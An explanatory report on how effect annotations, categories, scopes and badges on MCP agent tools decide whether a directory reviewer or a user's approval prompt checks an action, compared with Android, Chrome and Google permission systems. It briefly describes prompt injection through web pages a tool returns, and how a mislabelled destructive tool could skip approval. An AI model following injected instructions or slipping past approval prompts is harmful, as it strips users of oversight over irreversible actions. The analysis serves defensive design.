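# How tool labels in agent marketplaces affect which actions a person reviews

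## Tools, directories and the two points where a person can review

An AI agent is a system that uses a large language model to carry out tasks. It acts by calling tools, which are functions that read data or take actions outside the conversation, such as searching a calendar, sending an email or deleting a file. Without tools, the model can only produce text. The companies that build AI applications write some tools themselves. Outside developers write many others and publish them in public listings similar to app stores.

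A published tool usually has labels, which might mark it as read-only, list it under "finance", or show that the company running the listing has tested it. These labels can determine whether a person examines the tool before its public release and whether the agent asks its user before running it. Whether a label has either effect depends on who wrote it and what software reads it.

### How a tool call travels

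The dominant standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A server is a program that offers tools over MCP, and it can run on the user's computer or on the internet. The host is the application the user works in, such as ChatGPT or Claude. It runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls through components called clients, one for each server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the host keeps the full conversation and is responsible for enforcing consent, while each server receives only the context it needs.

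Suppose a user asks an assistant to remove a former colleague from an address book. The host has already requested a list of tools from the address-book server. For each tool, the server has returned a name, a description, the expected inputs and any annotations the tool's author supplied. In MCP, annotations declare a tool's effects. The model picks a tool from the list and fills in the inputs. The host sends the call to the server, which carries it out and returns a result. The host then passes the result to the model, which may make another call.

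A user can still step in after the model has picked a tool and before the host sends the call, since nothing in the address book has changed yet. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call. In a specification of this sort, "should" marks a recommendation, while a requirement would use "must". The same page leaves the design of the interface to each host, so a host can comply with the protocol without ever asking anyone to approve a call.

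*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 host applications with public code on GitHub and found that only 37.2% hold a tool call until a person approves it. Far more, 90.8%, log at least part of what happens, but a log only lets a person review an action after it has happened.

### Where the tools come from

A directory is any public listing of tools or of the packages that contain them, and a registry is a directory that software reads automatically. Directories differ a lot in how much anyone checks what they list. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the official MCP registry stores information about servers and pointers to their code, and it requires publishers to prove that they own the name they publish under. It leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and to downstream directories.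 Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Anthropic and OpenAI run their own directories, with conditions for entry.

Besides servers, a directory can list skills and plugins. In the open Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder of written instructions for a particular task, sometimes with scripts. A plugin is a larger package. Anthropic defines a plugin for Claude Code, its coding agent, as a folder of skills, servers and other components that are installed together.

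The supply of agent tools is large and growing fast. *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) reports that researchers at the AI company Cohere collected 696,291 tools from 123,069 server listings in seven public directories in May 2026. This is a count of what developers have published, and it doesn't measure what the tools do to the world or whether anyone runs them.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools from 19,388 MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Merlin Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used a language model to sort the tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which directly modify something outside the agent. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning checked samples and agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time. Over the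 sixteen months, action tools rose from 27% of tool use to 65%.

Stein could not see agents calling tools, so he measured use by counting downloads of server packages from two software repositories. He could match these packages to 3,854 of the servers, and he treated each download as one use of every tool on the server. The count leaves out many servers that run remotely, as well as the pre-checked servers that people add to chatbots such as Claude from a company's own directory. So the figures mostly describe developers installing software for themselves, where listing review is weakest. The starting figure is also slightly uncertain, because the chart caption in UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same work, gives 24%.

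None of this changes the direction of the trend. Among servers from registered companies, the rise was steeper, from 21% to 71%. Yet only 36% of published tools are action tools, so most still read or analyse. The growth came mainly from people installing tools that control a browser or a whole computer.

Adding a calendar entry and wiping a database both count as actions, so the 65% is not the share of tool use that should trigger a prompt. But the number of tools that could do harm has grown. Stein found 47 servers able to execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, and he cites cases of deployed agents deleting live databases by mistake.

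### Two reviews by two different people

A person can review a tool at two points. The first is listing review, when a directory checks a tool before or while offering it. A person or a program may do this check, and the result applies to everyone who uses the directory. The second is the approval prompt, which appears on one user's screen and pauses one call until that user allows or denies it.

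A directory reviewer can log in to a demonstration account, run the tool and compare its behaviour with its description. But no user has asked for anything yet, so the reviewer cannot know whose contact a call will delete or whether anyone wants it deleted. The user at the prompt knows this if the host shows the call's inputs, but generally cannot find out how the server's code will handle the request. Neither check can really replace the other, so a label that removes one can do harm even if the other remains.

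### Four kinds of label

Labels on tools answer several separate questions, and people run them together easily.

| Label | Example | Who sets it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect label | "may destroy data" | The tool's author | The host before a call; some directories before listing |
| Subject category | "finance" | The author or the directory | People browsing the directory |
| Permission scope | "read contacts" | The service that holds the data defines it, and the server requests it | The user at sign-in; the server on later requests |
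| Trust badge | "Verified" | The directory | People deciding what to connect |

The subject category is the label most likely to mislead. "Finance" covers both tools that look up exchange rates and tools that send money. Stein classified subject and effect separately, and found that servers for medical work typically helped with tasks like image processing and did not authorise prescriptions. If a directory sent every medical tool to a human reviewer, that person would spend much of their time on low-stakes tools and would not see a file-deleting tool listed under "productivity".

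Of the four labels, only a permission scope can be enforced. When a user signs in to a service and grants access to read contacts but not to change them, the service can refuse a deletion regardless of what the tool's author has declared. The Model Context Protocol specification also lets a server omit from its list any tools that the granted scopes do not permit, which hides those tools from the model. Effect labels are annotations, and the protocol's maintainers call every annotation a hint. In a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, they advise anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or sandboxing (running the software in an isolated environment).

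Trust badges show how much a directory's operator has checked a server. Anthropic calls the servers in its directory connectors and labels them Verified or Community. It uses the label Custom for servers that users add themselves. Verified means that Anthropic has tested the tools for quality and compatibility, but it does not mean that Anthropic has audited their security. The developer can also change the tools after they are tested.

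### One tool, from its author to a user's screen

A hypothetical address-book company publishes two tools on its server, a harmless search_contacts and a delete_contact that permanently erases a person's entry. Two versions of delete_contact have identical code, but the author has labelled one destructive and the other read-only, out of carelessness or to spare users the prompts. At each stage, the evidence on tool labels has to show whether changing only a tool's label would mean that a different person looks at it, or that nobody does.

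The author can publish either version, because nothing in the protocol checks a label against the code behind it. Under the specification, hosts should distrust annotations unless they trust the server. In theory, hosts should also treat an unlabelled tool cautiously, because MCP's default is that such a tool may destroy data. But the maintainers report on the Model Context Protocol blog that many servers ship without annotations and that hosts vary in how strictly they honour those defaults.

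At the official registry the label makes no difference. The check there concerns the company's right to the name, and both versions pass it.

The company directories do check tool labels. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* requires developers to justify each annotation in writing, and lists a mismatch between label and behaviour among the common reasons for rejection. The read-only version of delete_contact might well be rejected there, but a person may not be the one to catch it, because OpenAI can choose either automated scans or manual review. Anthropic also requires effect labels, scans each submission automatically and lists it as a Community connector by default. Reviewers test every tool by hand only for the Verified badge, and an automated assessment picks candidates for the badge by how useful they look to Claude's users. Going by these published rules, delete_contact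 would reach a human tester at Anthropic because its connector looked useful, not because the tool was labelled destructive.

Next a user finds the server, perhaps under a heading like "productivity", and connects it. If it has only a Community badge, Claude shows a reminder that nobody has reviewed it in depth. The sign-in page then lists the scopes the server requests. Granting only read access probably blocks delete_contact, whichever label it has, but accepting all the scopes does not.

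The label can matter most when the model calls the tool. In Claude, destructive tools always produce a prompt, and read-only tools can run without one, so a destructive tool falsely labelled read-only may run without a person checking the call. Majeed and colleagues reproduce code from two other hosts, neither of which checks an effect label at this point. NextChat sends the model's request straight to the server and only logs it, while ChatMCP opens a dialog that the user has to answer before the tool runs. Relabelling delete_contact would therefore not change whether a person reviews the call in either host.

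Once an approval prompt appears, the tool's label usually has no further effect. According to the maintainers' post, written nearly a year after annotations were introduced in March 2025, no MCP client shows them as context in approval prompts. The user has to judge from what else is on the screen, typically the tool's name and inputs. That is probably enough if the tool is called delete_contact, but the user would have much less information if the tool's author had named it sync_contacts.

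The label can also change after publication. OpenAI regularly fetches the tool definitions from published servers and compares them with the ones it holds. If the address-book company switched delete_contact from destructive to read-only, the old definition would stay in force until the new one passed automated checks. The company would not have to submit the plugin again, so a person might never see the change. The company could also leave the label and description alone and rewrite the code so that one call erases the whole address book. This is harder to catch, because calls go to the company's live server, so the new behaviour would start at once and a comparison of definitions would show no difference. OpenAI does look into reports from users, but a report would come only after someone had lost their contacts.

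## How phone, browser and account platforms decide which permissions ask or get audited

The address-book company could relabel delete_contact because an MCP annotation has no connection to what the code can do. Phone and browser makers tie what an app or extension declares to what it can do. Android, for example, blocks an app from reading contacts if it never declared access to them, whatever its developer writes in the app store. Google has also spent more than a decade sorting permissions for phones, browser extensions and online accounts into classes, which help determine whether the user sees a prompt, whether Google's reviewers take a closer look, or neither.

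### Android's protection levels

On Android, a permission is a named ability, such as reading contacts or recording audio. Developers must declare each permission they want in a file that ships with the app. Every permission has a protection level, and Google's *Permissions on Android* describes what must happen at each level before the app can use the permission.

| Protection level | What it covers | How an app gets the power |
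|---|---|---|
| Normal | Access that poses very little risk to privacy or to other apps, such as connecting to the internet | Android grants it on installation, and the store page lists it |
| Signature | Powers that an app or the operating system shares only with software from the same source | Android grants it if both carry the same signing certificate |
| Dangerous | Private data such as location and contacts, and actions with a larger effect on the phone | The user allows it in a prompt while the app is running |
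| Appop | Particularly powerful actions, such as drawing over other apps | The user switches it on in the phone's settings, on a page called Special app access |

Suppose a messaging app lets people send voice messages. The developer declares the microphone permission, which Android classifies as "dangerous", so installing the app does not grant it. When the user opens a conversation and taps the record button, the app checks for the permission, finds that it doesn't have it, and asks Android for it. Android shows a dialog, and the app gets the microphone only if the user allows it. Google advises developers to wait until a moment like this to ask, when the user can see what the permission is for.

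In Android 5.1 and below, according to the Android Open Source Project, users granted dangerous permissions when they installed or updated an app. Version 6.0 changed this so that users grant them while the app is running.

The permission dialog still covers a capability rather than a single action. Once a user lets an app send text messages, Android does not generally prompt again for each message. An agent's approval prompt pauses one call at a time, so it is a much finer check, and users will see far more prompts.

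One answer can also cover several permissions. Android puts related permissions into groups and shows requests from the same group together, which reduces the number of dialogs. Google gives the example of sending and receiving text messages, which might share a group. Receiving a text only exposes data, while a sent text reaches another person and cannot be recalled. An MCP developer could label receiving as read-only and sending as destructive. Android groups them by subject, so here a phone prompt is less precise than an accurate MCP annotation.

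### A rule for choosing when to ask

In *How to Ask For Permission*, Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012) at the University of California, Berkeley proposed a procedure for deciding which permissions need a prompt. At the time, Android showed users install-time warnings for 124 permissions, while Apple's iOS showed run-time dialogs for two. Each platform used one mechanism for everything. The Berkeley team wanted to choose the mechanism separately for each permission and use as little of the user's attention as possible, because they believed that people who see the same warning too often click through it without reading.

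Their rule asks up to five questions in order and stops at the first one that settles the matter:

1. Can the user undo the action with minimal effort? If so, grant the permission silently.
2. If an app abused the permission, would the result be merely annoying? If so, grant it silently.
3. Did the user start the action? If so, use a trusted interface.
4. Can the user alter the action? If so, use a trusted interface.
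5. Does the action have to work without the user's immediate approval? If not, show a prompt. If it does, warn the user at installation.

A trusted interface is a part of the screen that the platform controls, where the user grants a permission by doing the task itself. When an app wants photos, the phone opens its own photo chooser, and the app receives only the pictures the user picks. When an app wants to add events to a calendar, the phone first shows the events so the user can edit them. When the platform grants a permission without asking, it provides a record, such as a notice of which app last changed the wallpaper and a button to change it back.

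Browser makers are still developing the trusted interface. Google's *Rethink web permissions* (2025) describes a proposed element in web pages that lets people turn on features such as the camera in context, without unwanted interruptions. The browser supplies the text on the button, and Google's *An origin trial for a new HTML &lt;permission&gt; element* explains that websites cannot directly customise it. A site therefore can't use the button's wording to play down what the user is allowing.

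The rule gives quite different answers for three things an AI agent might do with someone's email and contacts.

If the host keeps a record and offers an undo button, the agent can archive a newsletter without asking, because the user can quickly move it back.

Next, the user asks the agent to email a landlord. Nobody can take the message back, and a wrong one could do real damage, but the user started the action. So the host would show the draft in its own window, with the recipient and text editable, and the user would press the host's send button. The user would be reviewing the action, though it would feel like an ordinary step in writing an email.

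Now suppose the agent is monitoring the inbox at night, sees a message bounce, and decides to call delete_contact on the intended recipient. The deletion is permanent, losing a contact is worse than an annoyance, the user did not start the action, and there is nothing to edit. The deletion can wait until morning, so under the rule the user gets a prompt. For actions that cannot wait, such as Felt and colleagues' example of a security app erasing the text messages on a stolen phone, the user has to agree in advance.

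If the user had asked the agent to remove the contact, delete_contact would have called for a trusted interface instead of a prompt. A label fixed to the tool can indicate whether the deletion is permanent, but not who started it. Felt and colleagues dealt with this by asking how apps typically use a permission. That is reasonable on a phone, where tapping a system-drawn button is good evidence of what the user wanted, but it works less well for agents. A model may call the same tool because the user requested it or because of something it read on a web page, and the host can't always distinguish the two.

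The Berkeley team sorted 83 smartphone permissions with the rule and found it could grant 55% silently and handle 23% with a trusted interface. Only 16% needed a prompt at run time, and 6% needed an install-time warning. The team then reviewed the twenty most popular free iPhone apps and estimated that a user would see an average of 0.25 prompts per app, and never more than one.

That second result is less impressive than it looks, because developers had built those apps for a platform with only two kinds of prompt. The team also did the sorting itself and did not test whether people make better decisions under the rule. Still, the rule is the clearest statement of the idea, important for agents, that a platform can protect people from most powers without asking them if it makes actions easy to undo or builds consent into the task.

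*I've Got 99 Problems, But Vibration Ain't One* (Egelman and Wagner, 2012) reports a survey in which 3,115 smartphone users rated how upset they would be about 99 risks, connected with 54 things that apps can do on a phone. In a follow-up, 41 users discussed the risks in their own words. They considered the lowest-ranked risks merely annoying, but said they might seek legal or financial retribution for the highest-ranked ones. The major phone platforms all warned about different actions, and as far as the researchers knew, none had based its choice on research with users.

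The ratings measure how bad an event would feel if it happened, but not how likely it is. The survey asked separately about people's experience with misbehaving apps. Even so, it let the people who would suffer the harm judge its severity, whereas in MCP the developer who publishes a tool decides whether to call it destructive.

### Browser extensions and their warnings

Extensions are small programs that add features to a browser, and outside developers write most of them, as they do with agent tools. In 2010, one in three Firefox users had at least one extension, and each ran with all of the user's privileges, so it could read and write any file and start other programs. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth, Saxena and Boodman, 2010) focuses mainly on buggy code written by well-meaning developers, because a malicious website could exploit a bug to gain all of the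 extension's privileges.

Their remedy was least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the powers its job requires. The team examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 88% needed less than the full set of privileges, but 76% used programming interfaces more powerful than they needed, which makes privileges hard to reduce. If an extension saves one setting through an interface that can write any file, it needs permission to write any file. An agent tool that runs arbitrary commands has the same problem, because even an accurate label has to describe the worst the tool could do.

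Google adopted the design for Chrome. A developer lists the permissions an extension needs, and Chrome gives it nothing else. In *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012) tested how much this helped. They reviewed 100 extensions by hand, the 50 most popular and 50 chosen at random, and found that 27 had flaws in the component that holds the extension's permissions. Without a permission system, an attacker could have used any of these flaws to gain every privilege of the browser. Under Chrome's system, 12 of the 27 extensions still exposed the contents of all websites, 8 exposed some private data such as browsing history, and the rest exposed little or nothing.

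Permission limits reduced the damage in more than half of the cases. The study covered only honest developers and left out extensions containing programs that run outside Chrome's controls. Carlini and colleagues recommend permissions as a second line of defence but say they are not effective enough to be the only defence.

In the same study, the 27 flawed extensions requested permissions at a slightly lower rate than the other 73, although the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected careless developers to request more dangerous permissions. Someone choosing which extensions to review can use permissions to judge how much harm a bug could do, but permissions don't seem to help much in predicting which extensions have bugs.

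Chrome also turns permissions into warnings, and the developer can't choose the wording. Google's *Permissions* lists the text of each warning. An extension that requests "bookmarks" produces the warning "Read and change your bookmarks", and "geolocation" produces "Detect your physical location". Many permissions, including the one for storing an extension's own data, produce no warning because Google considers them relatively harmless. Others produce none because they do little alone. The "cookies" permission, for instance, is useful only for websites the extension can already access, and that access has its own warning.

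Chrome merges warnings when one permission includes another. Chromium's *Extension Permissions* explains that an extension that can read the browsing history can also work out which sites the user visits most, so a request for both produces one warning. This makes the list shorter but less detailed. Five different permissions, including control of the browser's network connection and capture of a tab's contents, all produce the warning that the extension can read and change all data on all websites. The "bookmarks" permission covers both reading and changing bookmarks, so a user can't tell from the warning whether an extension only displays them or might delete them.

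The "activeTab" permission avoids a warning in a way that fits the Berkeley rule. It gives an extension access to the current page only after the user invokes the extension, and the access ends when the user closes the tab or moves to another site. Google's *Permission warning guidelines* recommend it to developers for this reason.

### Why an update can need fresh consent

Chrome disables an extension when an update adds a permission with a new warning, and the extension stays off until the user accepts the permission. Otherwise, a developer could publish a harmless extension, wait for it to gain users, and then silently add permissions that those users never agreed to.

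When an extension updates, Chrome compares warnings rather than permissions. Suppose an extension already has access to the browsing history. If an update adds the list of most-visited sites, there is no new warning and the extension keeps running. If the update adds geolocation, the warning about physical location is new, so Chrome turns the extension off and asks the user to approve the change.

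Chrome also keeps a record of the permissions each user has accepted. If an extension drops a permission in version 2 and restores it in version 3, Chrome asks users who started with version 2 to approve it, but not those who already accepted it in version 1. A separate calculation limits an extension to the access it requested. If it requested only Google's map pages and the user grants access to every Google site, under Chromium's specification it still gets only the map pages.

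Chrome's consent check is stricter than OpenAI's process for tool labels, where a changed definition goes through automated checks and the user may not be told. But like any comparison of declarations, it can miss a change in behavior. An extension that can already change data on all websites might correct spelling in one version and copy passwords in the next, and no new warning would appear because the permissions are identical. Unlike changes to a remote MCP server, though, the extension's new code has to go through the Chrome Web Store, where Google can examine it before users get it.

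### Permissions that trigger an audit

The permissions an extension requests affect how closely Google reviews it for the Chrome Web Store. Chromium Blog (2018) announced that extensions requesting powerful permissions would face additional compliance review, and they still do. Every submission gets an automated review, and some also need a manual one, especially when they request sensitive permissions, according to Google's *Check on your review status*.

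Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* explains why powerful permissions lead to a closer review. An extension with access to all websites can collect a person's browsing history, take data from banking pages or steal passwords. Reviewers also have to verify that each permission is necessary and used appropriately, which takes longer when the permission is powerful. New developers, new extensions and large code changes also lead to closer reviews, so an extension with modest permissions may get one too.

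Slower reviews give developers a reason to request fewer permissions. In April 2026, a surge of new extensions overwhelmed the Web Store's reviewers. Writing for the Web Store team in *PSA*, Benz (2026) advised developers to remove unused permissions, since reducing an extension's access at installation can speed up review. One developer replied that his submissions had been pending for over three weeks, and others had waited days to release urgent fixes.

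One reply suggests that the incentive is weaker than it could be. The developer's company had planned to rebuild some features to avoid requesting access to all sites, even though its customers would lose out, but never did because it found no clear statement of how that access affects review times. Another member of Google's team responded to calls for more openness by saying that details about the queue can help bad actors work out how the system operates. Any directory that reviews tools according to their labels would face this problem, because honest developers can respond to a review trigger only if they know about it, and publishing it would let dishonest developers design around it.

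Google Play, the app store for Android, has a more formal procedure. It first applied to text messages and call logs, after Google announced in October 2018 that it would restrict access to them. Developers whose apps already used these permissions had 90 days to remove them or submit a declaration explaining why the app needed them. Bankhead (2019) reported in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes* that tens of thousands of developers had complied, and that Google would start removing the apps of those who had not.

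Reviewers considered whether ordinary people would understand why that kind of app needs all of the data, how much the feature benefits the user, and how important the permission is to the app's main function. They also weighed the risk of giving every app with the same purpose such access, and looked for a way to do the job with less access. For example, an app that reads text messages only to pick up a verification code can use an interface made for that.

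Most of these considerations are about whether a permission fits the app's purpose. Reading call logs makes sense for an app that replaces the phone's dialler but is hard to justify for a game. The subject category is therefore useful for deciding what to review. Knowing that a tool is labelled "finance" tells a reviewer very little about whether it is dangerous, but a finance tool that requests permission to delete files is worth looking into.

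When a developer uploads a new version of an app, Google Play finds the permissions in the package and shows a form if one of them needs a declaration. According to Google's *Declare permissions for your app*, the developer must select the app's core functions from a list of supported uses, supply a video demonstration, and provide a test login if the functions are behind one. The Google Play team then reviews the app more extensively, which can take up to several weeks. If the developer removes the permission instead, the new version needs only the standard check and can appear within hours. Google Play blocks all other changes to the app, even to its store description, until the developer declares or removes the permission. For text message and call log permissions, Google may also remove an app that has no declaration or falls outside the permitted uses.

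Outside services reach the data in people's Google accounts through permission scopes, which Google sorts into similar tiers called non-sensitive, sensitive and restricted. A service that wants a sensitive scope has to go through verification and justify its request. For a restricted scope, such as one for reading a user's Gmail messages, the service also needs regular outside security assessments if it stores the data on its own servers or passes the data through them. An AI assistant that reads its users' Gmail from the cloud would normally need these assessments.

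Google classes sending email through Gmail as only a sensitive scope, so a service that can send messages in a user's name but cannot read any may avoid the outside assessment. That ranking makes sense if the main worry is a company leaking private data. It seems odd for agents, because a message sent by mistake is an irreversible act that a destructive label should flag. The other audits also emphasize privacy. Google Play's restrictions began with access to messages and call logs, and most of the dangers that Google lists for extensions with broad access involve stealing data. A directory of agent tools could copy the procedure, but it would need its own list of what to audit.

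### What enforcement changes

All of these systems, like MCP, depend on developers to declare what their software needs. Unlike MCP, they block access that a developer doesn't declare. If an Android app leaves out the contacts permission, it can't read the contacts and the feature that needs them doesn't work. If a Chrome extension leaves out access to a website, it can't read the pages there. Developers have to declare a permission to use it, so Google Play can safely start an audit from the declaration.

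A developer who labels delete_contact as read-only loses nothing, because the tool still deletes contacts and may trigger fewer prompts. A directory that audited only tools labelled destructive would therefore check the developers who labelled their tools honestly and miss mislabelled tools like this one.

Enforcement doesn't stop developers from declaring more permissions than they need, and many do, though warnings and slower reviews discourage it. It also doesn't control what an app does with a permission it has properly obtained. Android can keep an app away from the contacts, but once the user has let the app change them, Android doesn't check whether a particular deletion is a good idea. A person still has to judge that, and needs to see which contact is about to be deleted.

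How much of this could carry over to agent tools depends on where the tool does its work. If a server runs on the user's computer, a sandbox can keep it away from files and networks, much as Android restricts an app. A remote server is harder to restrict. If the address-book company stores the contacts in its own database, the deletion happens on its own machines, and neither the host nor the user's operating system can refuse it. If the contacts are in a Google account, Google can refuse the deletion when the user has granted only read access.

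## The labels MCP tools carry and what they can express

A host that can't block a deletion on a remote server can still ask the user before sending the call, and whether it asks may depend on the server's annotations. Four MCP annotations describe a tool's effects, and the tool's author can set each to true or false. An optional title gives the tool a display name.

### Four fields and their defaults

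The definitions below come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP) schema, the formal list of the protocol's messages and fields. The last column follows examples from the MCP blog.

| Annotation | Meaning | Default | What a host can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | True: the tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the approval prompt if true |
| destructiveHint | True: the tool may delete or overwrite things. False: it only adds | true | Warn the user if true |
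| idempotentHint | True: repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | false | Retry a failed call if true |
| openWorldHint | True: the tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does. False: its domain is closed, like an agent's memory | true | Distrust the tool's output if true |

The protocol's designers made annotations optional to keep publishing a server easy, so hosts need a rule for unlabelled tools. The default is to assume that such a tool may change things, destroy data, do more damage if repeated and reach the outside world. If that assumption is wrong, the user sees an unnecessary prompt, but if a host wrongly assumes the tool is safe, the user could lose their contacts.

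Every default is the most cautious value, so an annotation can only relax checks in a host that follows the defaults. If the company marks delete_contact as destructive, the host treats it as it would with no label. Marking search_contacts as read-only lets the host stop asking about it, which gives honest developers a reason to label their harmless tools. A destructive label gives a host new information only if the host ignores the defaults and treats unlabelled tools as safe.

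The destructiveHint and idempotentHint annotations apply only to tools that change something, because a tool that modifies nothing can't destroy data and does no damage when repeated. Both are meaningless when readOnlyHint is true, so the four fields have sixteen possible combinations but only ten distinct meanings, two for read-only tools and eight for the rest. The host also has to check readOnlyHint first. If an author sets readOnlyHint to true and leaves the other fields unset, destructiveHint defaults to true, and a host that checked it first would warn the user that a search might destroy data.

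idempotentHint has the least to do with review. Suppose the user approves a call and the connection drops before the result arrives. The host doesn't know whether the tool ran, and this hint helps it decide whether trying again is safe.

openWorldHint matters as much after a call as before it. A web search changes nothing, but the page it returns may contain instructions that an attacker wrote for the model to follow. The meaning of "open" also depends on where the server runs. It could cover anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the user's own machine, so two careful authors might label a search of the company wiki differently.

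### Labelling four tools

Here is how an honest author might label a web search tool, a tool that adds a contact, delete_contact, and a tool that runs any command in SQL, the standard database language.

| Tool | readOnlyHint | destructiveHint | idempotentHint | openWorldHint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search_web | true | no meaning | no meaning | true |
| add_contact | false | false | false | false |
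| delete_contact | false | true | true | false |
| execute_sql | false | true | false | true |

A host can use the labels on the first three tools to decide how to handle each call. It can run search_web without a prompt and treat the results as untrusted. It may still ask the user before running add_contact, but it need not warn about lost data. It should not retry that call without checking whether the first attempt failed, since a retry could create a duplicate entry. It should warn the user before running delete_contact, but a retry is harmless because deleting the same entry twice removes nothing more.

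The labels on execute_sql match the defaults in every field, so leaving them out would have had the same effect. The tool can run a SQL command that counts a company's customers or one that erases the whole customer table. The same labels apply to both, and they have to account for the erasure, so a host that follows them will also ask before the harmless count. Someone who uses the tool to look things up all day will see a prompt each time and may well turn the prompts off, which also removes the check before an erasure.

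The Model Context Protocol (MCP) page about tools includes an example tool called execute_sql, but uses it to illustrate a different feature and gives it no annotations. In MCP's own example server, Everything, only one of the 18 tools had annotations until May 2026, when the project merged *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, a change by the maintainer olaservo (2026).

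An author can avoid the problem by publishing two tools, one for reading and one for writing, and having the reading tool log in to the database with an account that can't write. The read-only label is then accurate because the database rejects any write from that account. But many tools combine actions, and splitting them all would give the model a much longer list of tools to choose from.

In *SEP-1862*, Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposes keeping the combined tool and letting its label change with each call. His example is a manage_files tool that has to be labelled destructive even though it can also just read a file. Under his proposal, the host would send the server the tool's name and the intended inputs. The server would return a new definition of the tool, labelled for that operation alone, and the host would then decide whether to prompt the user. If the server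 doesn't support this, the host would use the fixed label.

That would spare users many pointless prompts about manage_files, where one input names the action. It would help less with execute_sql, because the server would have to work out from a command's text whether it changes anything. The same server writes both labels, so a host with no reason to trust the fixed one has no more reason to trust the new one. A reviewer also objected that the reply repeats the list of inputs the tool expects, and it isn't clear what a host should do if this differs from the list it has just used.

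### When a host may believe a label

MCP added annotations in the 26 March 2025 revision of its specification. Before then, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it. But according to the Model Context Protocol blog, he asked what a host could do with a flag it knew it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic, who had written the proposal, argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the title.

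As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint, requires hosts to treat hints as untrusted by default, and lets each host decide how much to rely on them based on the server they come from.

Spahr-Summers's objection is hard to answer for an unknown server. Any informative label gives the host a reason to check less, so the developers with the most to gain from a false label are those whose tools most need checking. The objection is weaker when one organisation runs both the host and the server. The main risk is then a mistake rather than a lie, and the labels are a convenient way to tell the host which of the organisation's own tools need a prompt.

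Hosmer's point about titles also deserves more weight than it got. A misleading title can do as much harm at an approval prompt as a misleading tool name. If delete_contact has the title "Refresh contacts", the host may ask for approval and the user may still approve the deletion, thinking it is a refresh. The Model Context Protocol blog overlooks this when it treats the title as safe to use from any server on the grounds that the worst outcome is a bad display name.

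The revision of 28 July 2026 keeps the compromise. Hosts "must" consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers, which is stronger than the "should" attached to keeping a person in the loop. The Model Context Protocol schema adds that hosts should never base decisions about using tools on annotations from untrusted servers. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists many changes since the previous revision, none of them to the four hints.

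The rule is firmly worded but requires very little in practice, because each host decides which servers to trust. According to the blog, most hosts trust any server the user has installed and make no further distinction. If a user installs the address-book server after a glance at its listing, such a host will also trust the server's labels. The host can then claim to follow the rule even though nobody has checked any of the labels against the code.

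### What no combination of values can say

Even an honest author cannot use the four fields to tell a host whether the user can undo an action. destructiveHint only separates adding from deleting or overwriting. Sending an email adds a message to someone's inbox, so an author could fairly set destructiveHint to false even though nobody can recall the email. A tool that moves files to a recycle bin removes them from their folder, but the user can easily put them back. Whether the user can easily undo an action is the first question in Felt and colleagues' rule for phone permissions.

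The fields don't cover the sensitivity of data either. A tool that reads the weather and one that reads saved passwords can have identical labels if both are read-only and work only on files stored on the user's computer. The fields also don't show who is affected. Deleting a contact from a private address book gets the same label as deleting one from an address book shared by a whole office, and a tool that messages one friend can have the same label as one that messages ten thousand customers.

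The labels also can't express cost. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that has 1,500 euros for a trip and books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but the total exceeds the budget. The agent cancels the hotel but can't get a refund on the flight. Both bookings only add something, so an honest author might label neither tool destructive, and no annotation could have given the host the price or the refund terms.

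Their paper applies ideas from database research to agents and includes a census of the annotations on 98,291 published tools. They list eight ways a series of actions can leave the world in a state nobody intended. For each one, they work out what a host would need from the tools to rule it out, and check whether MCP's annotations can express it.

| What goes wrong | What the host would need | In the annotations? |
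|---|---|---|
| One action happens twice, such as a payment | A way to make a repeated request count once | Partly, through idempotentHint |
| A task finishes although a necessary action never happened | A reliable report of the outcome, and a way to make several actions succeed or fail together | No |
| The agent refunds a payment that never went through | The outcome, before it tries to reverse anything | No |
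| An abandoned task leaves something behind | A working undo, or a way to prevent the leftovers | No |
| An action takes effect before the task is settled | A preview or a temporary hold | No |
| A finished action relies on another that the agent later withdraws | A record of which actions depend on which, and control over when they become final | No |
| Two agents make conflicting changes to the same thing | Coordination over whatever they share | No, openWorldHint shows only outside contact |
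| An outsider acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws | Control over who can see an action, and when | No |

Even the partial entry, idempotentHint, is weak, because it marks a call as safe to repeat but doesn't supply an identifier that a payment service could use to recognise the second request as a copy of the first. A developer can add an identifier to the tool's inputs, and can also provide previews, refunds and status checks. But every host then needs code specific to that tool, which a shared label was supposed to make unnecessary.

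Trofimov and Novikov study whether a task ends consistently, not whether a person should approve each step, so not every row describes a gap in review. The rows about undoing and previewing matter most for an approval prompt. If a tool could declare that it offers a preview, the host could run the preview first and show the user the actual flight and price. If it could declare a working undo, the host might not need to ask for approval.

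### The consequential flag in GPT Actions

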